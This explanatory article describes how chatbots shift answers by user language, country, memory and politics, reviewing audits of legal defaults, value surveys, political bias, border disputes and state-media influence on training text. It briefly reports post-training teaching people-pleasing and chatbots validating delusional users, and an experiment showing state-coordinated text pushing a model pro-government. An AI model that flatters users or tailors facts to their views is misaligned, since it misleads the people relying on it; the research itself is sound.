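# How general-purpose chatbots adapt answers to a user's country, culture and politics

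## How a chatbot's answer comes to depend on who is asking

General-purpose chatbots are computer programs that answer questions and write text on almost any subject in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. The companies offer much the same product in nearly every country, but two people who ask the same question may get different answers depending on their country, language, past conversations and apparent politics. Localisation means adapting answers to a country's language, law, institutions or customs, while personalisation means adapting them to one user, based on what that user has said or done.

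ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), although that count can include someone with several accounts or devices more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year before, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Adding the two figures would be misleading because one is weekly, the other is monthly, and many people use both chatbots.

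Users differ widely even within one country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. The conversations took place between April 2023 and July 2025 in 65 languages, and about 39 per cent were not in English. These volunteers are not a representative sample of Australians, so the exact shares are unreliable, but a chatbot that inferred country from language would clearly have been wrong often.

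### Where information about the user gets in

A chatbot's answer depends on the model and on the text the model receives. Training fixes the model's internal numbers, which are the same for everyone using a given version. The text differs from user to user. It includes the question and often a good deal that the user never typed.

A chatbot is first trained on general text, which settles what it falls back on when a user leaves something out. A model trained on far more text about American employment law than Australian will tend to answer an employment question in American terms if the user doesn't name a country. A chatbot's default context is the country, legal system or values it assumes when the user has given none. Ma and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe a lean towards Western or American norms and ways of writing.

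The model then goes through post-training, further training that shapes how it answers. Typically, people or other models compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. Developers also write down the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to follow a public document, the Model Spec. Post-training can also instil unintended habits. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, trace chatbots' people-pleasing to this stage. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, hints about a user's opinions help to predict which answers will score well, so training might teach the model to use those hints.

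Everything else reaches the model as text. The system prompt comes first. It contains instructions from the company or developer, and the user usually cannot see it. It may set the tone, rule out topics or state today's date. A company can also include the user's country, and that one line can change every answer that follows.

A chat service can know roughly where a user is and which language she prefers before she types anything. Each request carries a network address, from which the company can estimate her country, and her browser normally adds a header listing her preferred languages. The interface language she picks in the settings also suggests where she is from or which language she prefers. Ma and colleagues note that WildChat stored the country, the state, a scrambled network address and the request header with each conversation. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether a particular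 company passes any of this information to its model.

Memory is a feature that carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions (standing requests that the user writes once), stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the system selects what looks relevant to each question. The feature originally relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on all past conversations unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI calls the background process that compiles memories from the chat history "dreaming". In a harmless example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user once mentions liking Thai food and the preference later affects a lunch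 suggestion, but a remark about a union meeting could affect later answers in the same way.

The conversation itself may name a country, or it may contain a cultural cue, such as a shop name or phone format, that hints at the user's background. People in the Australian logs mentioned the Australian Taxation Office, Fair Trading NSW and Australia Post. Using a cautious classifier, Ma and colleagues found only 1,288 conversations about something recognisably Australian, roughly 3.4 per cent of the total. Most of the others probably didn't depend on the user's country, since a translation or a piece of code is much the same anywhere. When the answer does depend on the country and the user doesn't mention it, the chatbot has to rely on some other signal, ask, or fall back on its default.

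Many chatbots search the web before answering and add what they find to the model's input. The search's wording and language affect which pages it returns. A query in German about notice periods tends to bring up pages from Germany, which help someone in Munich but can mislead a German speaker working in Zurich, where Swiss law applies.

### What can change in the answer

A signal about the user can change five things: the style and units of an answer, the law or institution it applies, the viewpoints it includes, the facts it states, and what it withholds. Suppose three people tell the same chatbot that they lost their jobs on Friday and were given no reason by their boss, and ask what they can do. One writes in English from Houston and another in German from Munich. The third writes from Melbourne in Persian, the second most common language after English in the Australian logs.

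Style is the easier part to adapt. The replies should be in English, German and Persian, with sums in US dollars, euros and Australian dollars respectively. The Persian reply needs some thought, because a deadline given only in the Iranian calendar would be awkward on an Australian form. It should also give the tribunal's name in English so that the user can look it up.

The answer also has to reflect the law where the user works. In Texas an employer can dismiss a worker for almost any reason or none, with exceptions such as discrimination, and a worker usually has 180 or 300 days to file a federal discrimination complaint. In Germany an employer generally needs recognised grounds to dismiss someone who has worked for six months in a business with more than ten staff, and the employee has three weeks from receiving the written notice to go to the labour court. In Melbourne the worker has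 21 days from the date the dismissal took effect to apply to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, provided she has worked there for long enough. The German and Australian limits are the same length, but the German one starts when the notice arrives, so it can expire while the employee is still working through a notice period. Someone in Munich who followed the Melbourne rule and waited for the last day of work could lose a good case. The language used by the woman in Melbourne suggests Iran, but Iran's labour code does not apply to her job.

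When a user asks whether the boss acted fairly, the answer can also vary in which viewpoints it presents. A reply to someone in Houston could set out the arguments Texans have about dismissal, or it could add the case for the German system. It could also give mainly the employers' side, or mainly the unions', because of something in the user's history.

Factual answers are different, because if the Persian speaker reads that she has 21 days and an English-speaking colleague from the same shop reads 30, at least one of them has a wrong answer. The same goes for research findings. If a chatbot tells a union member that strict dismissal laws have no effect on hiring and tells a shop owner that they destroy jobs, it has misled at least one of them.

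Withholding information is harder to notice because everything in the reply may be true. One user might get the deadline, the form and the name of the tribunal, while another is politely advised to consult a lawyer.

The law a chatbot cites should vary with the user, although the facts should not, because the original message doesn't say where the user works. What the three people can do depends on the law that covers their jobs, so they are asking three different questions in the same words, and three different answers can all be correct. A single answer for everyone would be wrong for somebody or too vague to use. One way to check a difference is to add the missing place to the question and see whether the answers still differ. The deadline for a worker dismissed in Melbourne to apply to the Fair Work Commission, for example, is the same whoever asks. A difference that remains is usually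 an error, but not always. A lawyer and a teenager may reasonably get different selections from the same facts, and governments dispute some facts, such as where a border runs. OpenAI's localisation policy permits changes of language or tone but not of the substance or balance of facts.

Companies want their chatbots to be neutral, accurate and relevant to where the user lives. Definitions of neutrality vary, but here it means not favouring a side in a dispute. These aims can conflict. An answer that treats dismissal without a reason as a normal part of employment is relevant in Houston, but it takes a side in a debate that continues elsewhere and among some Texans. Giving both political camps equal space looks neutral but can misrepresent the evidence when one camp is wrong about a fact. A government may also require a false statement or forbid a true one, and a chatbot that complies gives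 a less accurate answer.

### How researchers detect the differences

Each of the three workers sees only one reply, so none can tell what changed. Researchers look for such changes with a paired audit, a test that asks the same question repeatedly and changes only one signal about the user.

To test whether the Melbourne worker gets a worse answer by writing in Persian, an auditor can start with an English message and its Persian translation, both naming Melbourne. If only the English version named the city, the auditor could not separate the effect of the language from the effect of the place. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) uses the same reasoning, starting from the principle that messages with the same meaning in different dialects should get equally good responses.

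Next, an auditor needs to limit other influences on the answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) switched off memory and chat history, and used a fresh browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question. They sent matching prompts within seconds of each other, so that an unannounced update was unlikely to fall between them. They could not rule out that a company was sending different accounts to different versions of its model. To study memory itself, an auditor would instead leave memory on, give two accounts different histories, and ask both the same question.

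She must then ask each question many times, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. Wang and colleagues put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five times. On average, two runs of the same question in the consumer product were either both right or both wrong 94.8 per cent of the time. In an audit of 200 questions with one answer per version, about ten would therefore be right in one version and wrong in the other even if the signal had no effect. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the least consistent system in the test, the number would be about 18. Most of the questions in Wang and colleagues' test had a definite right answer, and open-ended advice probably varies more.

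Small differences between languages are hard to detect with a single question. Suppose half of all replies mention a trade union, whichever language the user writes in. With *n* replies in each language, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce) is the square root of 0.5/*n*. That is 32 percentage points with five replies per language and still 7 points with a hundred. Auditors can instead spread the replies over many questions, so that chance differences average out.

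Graders then score the replies against criteria that the auditor fixed in advance, preferably without knowing which user got which reply. Scoring is more reliable for correctness than for tone. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 items by hand and agreed with their automatic scoring on 98.7 per cent, but when two research assistants for Kirgis and colleagues rated replies for qualities such as flattery and pushback, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. Finally, a statistical test such as a paired t-test shows whether the average difference between matched replies is larger than chance would explain.

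Many researchers test chatbots through a developer interface, or API, which is a cheap and quick way for a program to send questions straight to the model. This leaves out much of what a company adds to the model in its consumer product, including the hidden system prompt and memory. When Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts by both routes between March and May 2026, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. Some gaps were far larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the developer interface on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, even after the researchers reverse the moral facts. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly made the developer interface about as inconsistent as the product but barely changed the accuracy gap, which averaged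 6.5 points before and 6.4 after when the direction of each difference is ignored.

An auditor cannot simply correct for the difference between the developer interface and the chat product, because its direction varies by model. Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in the chat product, while ChatGPT-5 was somewhat worse in the chat product. The sizes of these differences are rough estimates, since each condition had 14 scenarios. The same developer version also reversed its behaviour completely between tests two months apart, so an audit needs to record the date as well as the model name.

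Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes used the same model version. They also turned memory off, so they did not measure how far a chatbot that has stored a year of someone's conversations departs from the bare model. The dialect framework recommends that anyone auditing a copy of a chatbot also enter some of the same prompts into the real one by hand and compare the replies.

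## The country and values a chatbot assumes when it is told nothing

If a user asks "How much notice does my employer have to give me?" without naming a country, a chatbot can ask which country they mean, compare several countries, keep to general principles, or assume a country and answer for it. The last option is the risky one because the answer reads just as fluently when the chatbot has assumed the wrong country.

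The choice of country probably reflects the training text, which covers different countries in different languages. Americans wrote a large share of the English web pages about income tax, so the phrase often appears near mentions of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Chinese pages on the subject mostly concern mainland China. The chatbot therefore picks a country based on the language of the question, even if no engineer intended it to.

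Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, give the small share of non-English training text as one plausible explanation for the behaviour they measured. Only about 8 per cent of the training text for Meta's Llama 3 was multilingual material in languages other than English. American raters and product teams may strengthen the behaviour during post-training, and a company may also add hidden instructions. Wang and Suresh could not separate these causes.

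### Whose law the answer applies

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short legal and administrative topics, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in English and Chinese. They removed anything that named a country, statute or agency. They tested four models from US companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

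The researchers gave each model every topic in both languages under three conditions: no system prompt; a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, direct and concise; and a system prompt with instructions to give a single best response. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each answer, labelled it by the country whose rules it applied. An answer that cited the Internal Revenue Service counted as American even if it never mentioned the United States.

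The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer, with all seven models weighted equally. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding and a few refusals.

| System prompt | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another country's | Several countries compared | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None added | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
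| Helpful and concise | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| One answer only | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

When the models were free to give more than one answer, they answered for China about half the time in Chinese and for the United States about a quarter of the time in English, where they more often compared several countries. Requiring one answer tripled the share of English answers that used US rules, to 74.5 per cent, but barely changed the share of Chinese answers that used China's, which was 53.3 per cent. English therefore looks like the stronger cue only when the models must give one answer. Asking for a concise answer had no such effect, so brevity alone does not seem to make a model choose a country.

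The maker's nationality affected the answers much less than the language did. Across the three conditions, the American models applied US rules in under 1 per cent of their Chinese answers, and the Chinese models applied China's rules in about 3 per cent of their English ones. All seven models shifted in the same direction under every system prompt, but by different amounts. GPT-5.4 used US rules in 25 per cent of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54 per cent.

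Switching to a chatbot from another country would therefore not help a Chinese speaker in Vancouver. She risks getting Chinese law if she writes in Chinese and American law if she writes in English. Native English speakers in Canada also risk getting American law. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting chatbot tax advice that had applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the missing country or state at the top which country's rules the answer covers.

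One person labelled all the answers, which is a small weakness here. A second coder relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83.3 per cent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That much disagreement could not create gaps of 40 or 50 points between the languages.

The wording of the questions is a bigger concern. The Chinese topics use simplified characters, the standard script in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the script itself was a clue to the country. The Chinese term for at least one topic, "administrative reconsideration", is also the name of a procedure in mainland law. Such clues may explain part of the effect that Wang and Suresh attribute to input language. They say that they measured what happens when someone submits matched English and Chinese prompts, and did not isolate the effect of language alone.

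The test also differs from ordinary use, because people who need help rarely type a bare noun phrase and often mention a city or an agency. Wang and Suresh accessed the commercial models through developer interfaces and could not rule out hidden instructions from the providers. Their figures describe what a model does when the language is almost its only clue. The figures cover only two languages, so they don't show whether the Persian speaker in Melbourne would get Iranian labour law.

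### Whose values the answer reflects

Some questions can be answered without knowing the user's country but still call for a judgement about what is acceptable, such as whether a parent may smack a child. Researchers usually test a model's default values with a survey that people in many countries have already answered. They ask the model each question with the same answer options, record its answers over many runs, and work out which country's respondents gave the most similar answers.

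Researchers often test chatbots with questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about family, religion, politics and morals, or from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions that Durmus and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to Wang and Suresh's summary of the early results, Durmus and colleagues found that models' default answers most resembled opinion in the United States and parts of Western Europe, and Tao and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024 using the World Values Survey. Nearly all such evidence came from American models, so it was unclear whether a model made elsewhere would differ.

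Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared the answers of ten American and ten Chinese models with those of Chinese and American people. They used 19 items from the World Values Survey, each asking how justifiable an action such as divorce or euthanasia is on a scale from 1 to 10. They also used the 36 statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight someone gives to concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. Each model answered 20 times in every condition. The human answers came from thousands of Chinese and American respondents to the first survey and about 500 from each country for the second.

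To compare a model with a person, Haslett and colleagues treated each set of answers as a list of numbers. They first rescaled each list to an average of zero and a standard spread, so that a habit of giving high marks to everything would not count. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

After this rescaling, the result is the same as an ordinary correlation. It is 1 when the items have the same order and spacing in both lists, about 0 when the lists are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposites.

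Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, their average similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than to Chinese respondents, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Giving the survey in the respondents' own language raised the similarity by about 0.04, and telling the model that it shared their nationality had about the same effect. A few items accounted for much of the gap. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

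The study's title overstates its evidence, because Haslett and colleagues compared the models with only two nationalities. A model that is closer to Americans than to Chinese people might be closer still to Canadians or Swedes. Five of the 20 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused to answer some World Values Survey items in all 20 runs, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis of that survey. National averages also hide differences between individuals. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. None of the 20 models is among today's leading ones.

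Haslett and colleagues can only guess why Chinese models score this way, because the companies keep their training data secret. About half of web text is in English, and some Chinese developers may have trained on the output of American models. Standard post-training also rewards harmlessness, which is close to the "care" that American respondents rated highly and Chinese respondents rated as average.

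The difference in tasks could explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Wang and Suresh, who found that models often assume China's law when asked a question in Chinese. A model can rate divorce on a scale from 1 to 10 without choosing a country, but it can hardly describe a minimum wage in any detail without choosing one, and most of the Chinese text on that subject in its training data concerns China.

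### Models and the politics of their makers

Questions about divorce and corporal punishment may also miss a model's politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) used a less direct test in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as the American whistleblower Edward Snowden, without hinting that they wanted an opinion. They used whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. In a fresh conversation, the same model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. The researchers tagged each person with political ideas, such as environmentalism or centralised government, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

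Both the language and the maker's region affected the portraits. The contrast was especially clear between American models writing in English and Chinese models writing in Chinese. The American models portrayed Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists far more favorably, while the Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini rated figures linked to progressive causes more highly than the others did, and xAI's Grok favoured those linked to national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people tagged with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to people tagged with centralised planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the home market and Alibaba for an international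 one.

Chinese models can therefore seem American in their views on divorce but Chinese in their views on Hong Kong. One possible reason is that China's censorship rules restrict discussion of Hong Kong activists much more than discussion of divorce. Another is that Buyl and colleagues let the models answer in prose, while Haslett and colleagues asked for a number.

The word "creators" in the title suggests a cause that the study did not establish. Region and language are hard to separate. The Russian model YandexGPT, for example, officially supports only Russian and English and probably learned from a lot of Russian text. Each model also rated its own writing, so it is hard to tell whether a model writes harshly or judges harshly. In an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), co-author Tijl De Bie said that the effects may be small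 in isolation but could add up because so many people use these systems.

### Disputed territory

Borders are a sharper test than biographies, because two countries that claim the same land cannot both be right. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) turned a Wikipedia list of 251 disputed territories into multiple-choice questions in the languages of the countries that claim them, 49 in all. In their example, the model was asked about Ceuta, a city on the North African coast that Spain governs and Morocco claims. It answered "Spain" in Spanish and English and "Morocco" in Arabic.

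Li and colleagues asked models the same questions about disputed territories in several languages, and measured consistency by how often a model named the same country in each pair of languages. A version of GPT-3 did so 63 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent for random guessing. The researchers also tested whether a model favours the country whose language the question is in. They compared its answers in the language of the country that controls the territory with its answers in the other claimants' languages. If it names the controlling country much more often in that country's language, the language is influencing the answer.

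Later studies disagree about how much language matters. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that switching from English to French, Russian or Chinese rarely changed a model's position on disputes between countries. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model favoured Korea's side in East Asian disputes, including the one with Japan over the Dokdo islands (Takeshima in Japanese), even when the question was not in Korean. That model's answers seem to have depended more on who made it than on the language of the question.

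The largest recent test, Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), suggests one reason for the disagreement. Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Ten statements favoured Russia and ten favoured Ukraine. They covered ten topics, two of which concerned Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Each model rated each statement ten times in each language, for a total of 67,200 ratings. For each language, he subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance that can range from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

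The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but most strongly in Ukrainian, with a balance of −70, compared with −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. A multiple-choice test that asked only which side was right would probably have missed this difference, because the answer would have been "Ukraine" each time. Someone who reads a full explanation of the war, however, could find that the chatbot assigns blame more firmly in Ukrainian than in Russian.

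Chupilkin also matched languages to countries. The balance leaned further towards Russia in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Among 41 donor countries, it leaned further towards Ukraine where governments had given more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71).

The far end of his ranking should be read with more caution. The least pro-Ukrainian balance, −27, came from Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The country's military ties with Russia might explain this, but so might the small amount of Sango in models' training data. A model that processes Sango poorly may give all the statements middling ratings, which would move the balance towards zero for reasons unrelated to politics. A lack of training data can't explain the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, because models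 are trained on plenty of Russian.

Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda reaches models through their training text, although he did not trace it there. Waight, Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from China in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, and found that 1.64 per cent of its Chinese documents matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

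The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, further on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. Such text can therefore shift a model's answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much of a commercial chatbot's behaviour comes from it.

The problem could be worse in smaller languages, where a government may publish much of what exists online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web text in Uyghur. State media can also reach a chatbot's answers through web search. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that 16.7 per cent of AI systems' citations to a country's own news outlets went to state-controlled ones when the question was in the national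 language, compared with 6.0 per cent when it was in English.

### From survey answers to real conversations

Many of these results come from asking a model to pick a letter or a number. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that forcing a model to choose from set answers does not reflect typical use. Buyl and colleagues make a similar point and add that models tend to favour an option because of its position in the list. A survey score could therefore be a poor guide to the answers users read.

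Wang and Suresh's legal audit gives a rough idea of the problem because it tested the same models with and without a forced choice. The forced answers correctly showed the direction in which each language shifts the models. But they also suggested that an English speaker gets American law three times in four, while the rate without a forced choice was about one in four. Refusals also complicate surveys of values. Several models would not rate abortion until Haslett and colleagues gave them a nationality, so the resulting scores don't describe what an ordinary user who asks about abortion would see.

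In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages instead of answering multiple-choice questions. The prompts were in 16 languages and covered 14 topics, including immigration and gender. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten that were meant to be neutral. The researchers converted the passages into numbers that represent their meaning, trained a simple classifier to tell the "for" passages from the "against" ones, and used it to place the neutral passages between the two. If the neutral passages sit closer to the "for" side in Thai than in English, the text the model writes as neutral is more favourable in Thai.

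Language also mattered in free writing. Of the variation that followed a pattern, 62 per cent was linked to the language of the prompt and only 12 per cent to the choice of model. The direction depended on the topic, so no language was consistently more conservative or more liberal. A survey that gives a model one score for its values in Thai would miss this. But Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of each prompt, so some of the effect may come from the wording of those translations.

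The patterned part made up only 12 per cent of the variation. The other 88 per cent was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and came mainly from how the researchers worded the request. This variation hardly changed when they switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words. An auditor therefore has to vary the wording, because repeating one question a hundred times would miss most of the variation. Even ten differently worded prompts did not reliably establish one model's position on one topic in one language.

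How a user phrases a question can matter more than the language she asks it in, and no survey score can predict the answer she will get. Averages over many conversations are more predictable. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare commercial models' answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, without telling them which was which. The raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. The pattern also held for questions that real users had typed, taken from WildChat and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

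## Asking users about themselves before answering

A chatbot that doesn't know which country a user means can ask. An intake question is a question about the user, asked at sign-up or before an answer, and the chatbot uses the reply to shape later answers. This means the chatbot doesn't have to guess, but answering takes the user's time, and some questions are more intrusive than others.

### Where the questions appear

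An undated walkthrough by the company Twofold shows ChatGPT asking new users at sign-up, "What brings you to ChatGPT?" Users choose one of five replies, such as school or work, and ChatGPT then suggests prompts to match. The question doesn't cover their country or political views.

Other questions are in the settings, where users have to look for them. In ChatGPT, these mostly concern the style of its answers. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, and users can also pick a ready-made personality. But a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, can override that personality, according to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*.

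Custom instructions are closer to a blank form, where users can also describe themselves, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* lists a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. The text applies to every chat, including existing ones, until the user edits it or switches it off. If a user lost her job, the line "I work in a shop in Melbourne" would settle which dismissal law applies, but she would have to think of writing it beforehand.

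OpenAI's guide to custom instructions contains no question about political affiliation, although users can enter theirs in the text box. Other companies design their own forms, so ChatGPT's forms don't show whether Claude, Gemini or Grok asks users about their politics.

Clarifying questions during the conversation don't require planning ahead, because the chatbot asks them only when an answer depends on the reply. In *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a legal question-answering system that uses this approach. The user first selects her location, which determines the applicable law. The system then generates questions, with answer options, about key facts missing from her message before writing its analysis.

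A chatbot can also answer part of the question straight away. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A bad reply states one deadline as if it applied everywhere, and a refusal to discuss housing law is safe but useless. The recommended reply offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair. It then asks where the tenant lives and when she gave notice, and doesn't state a deadline until it has the answers.

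### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of guessing exceeds the cost of asking. If *p* is the chance that the chatbot's guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of asking, the chatbot should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot is 60 per cent sure of a user's country and that asking her does 1 point of harm in time and annoyance. If she wants a legal deadline and a wrong one would do 10 points of harm, guessing has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, so the chatbot should ask. Asking remains the better choice until the chatbot is at least 90 per cent sure. If the country only affects whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the wrong unit would do half a point of harm, guessing has an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, so the chatbot should just answer. It should never ask about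 the unit, since even a certain mistake would do less harm than the question.

The idea of asking users questions before answering is older than chatbots. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's design principles, which recommend using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while considering the burden it places on the user. That burden also varies with the situation. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person overseeing several tasks, where a question about one task takes attention that another may need.

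In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a program that decides whether to ask the user a question before answering. It lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's possible replies and scores the answer it could give after each one. It then subtracts a penalty for the effort of reading the question and writing the reply, and asks only if the result is higher than the score for answering immediately. A question has no value if every reply would lead to the same answer, however much uncertainty about the user remains.

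In a test on household tasks, the program satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. It also did about 6 per cent better than a version that always asked. The test used language models to simulate users, however, so it couldn't show whether real people would get bored with the questions or quit.

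Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested letting users correct an answer afterwards. In that case, asking first often brought no benefit, because a wrong guess took only one more message to fix. This fits the temperature example, since anyone told that London will reach 68 degrees tomorrow can tell that something is wrong. But users may never correct a wrong legal deadline, because it looks just like a right one.

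Stating the assumption makes such an error easier to spot. A reader in Munich who sees "For a job in Australia, you have 21 days" can tell that the answer isn't for her. To extend the illustration, suppose reading the stated assumption carries a penalty of 0.1 points and making a correction carries a penalty of 1 point. If 80 per cent of readers whose country was guessed wrong notice the assumption, the expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.22 points. That is far better than the 4 points for a silent guess and slightly worse than the 1 point for asking. Stating the assumption would beat asking only if more than about 86 per cent noticed.

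A chatbot can also answer for several countries at once. With units this adds almost no length, and "20 °C (68 °F)" works for everyone. An answer about being fired can stay short with a line each on Texas, Germany and Australia, but that doesn't help someone in Zurich, or someone in Munich with an employer in Houston who doesn't know which line applies to her. Wang and Suresh found in an audit that chatbots often infer the country from the language. They suggest a brief comparison when the chatbot has to answer before it knows the location, but warn that long comparisons are hard to read and that frequent questions can burden newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. Nobody has yet tested their proposals on users.

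### Do chatbots ask?

Older models almost never asked users about themselves before answering. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 trivia-style questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable interpretation. One was when *MasterChef Junior* started in 2018, which depends on whether the user means the American or the British broadcast. Asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. But when answering, even the Claude models, which asked most often, asked a clarifying question in only about 5 per cent of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

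Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but hide it, which is probably too strong. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was a general tendency to answer "ambiguous". The test also asked for a direct answer, which does little to encourage clarifying questions.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often the longer they reasoned.

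Real questions give a better idea of how often a missing country matters. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 3.1 about 3,000 English questions that people had asked chatbots. About 9 per cent of the answers used American laws, institutions or norms although nothing in the question pointed to the United States, and web search didn't reliably help. The rate must be higher for questions about law or tax, because many questions in the collection, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. The model that graded the answers also missed about a quarter of the failures that human annotators had marked across the study's criteria.

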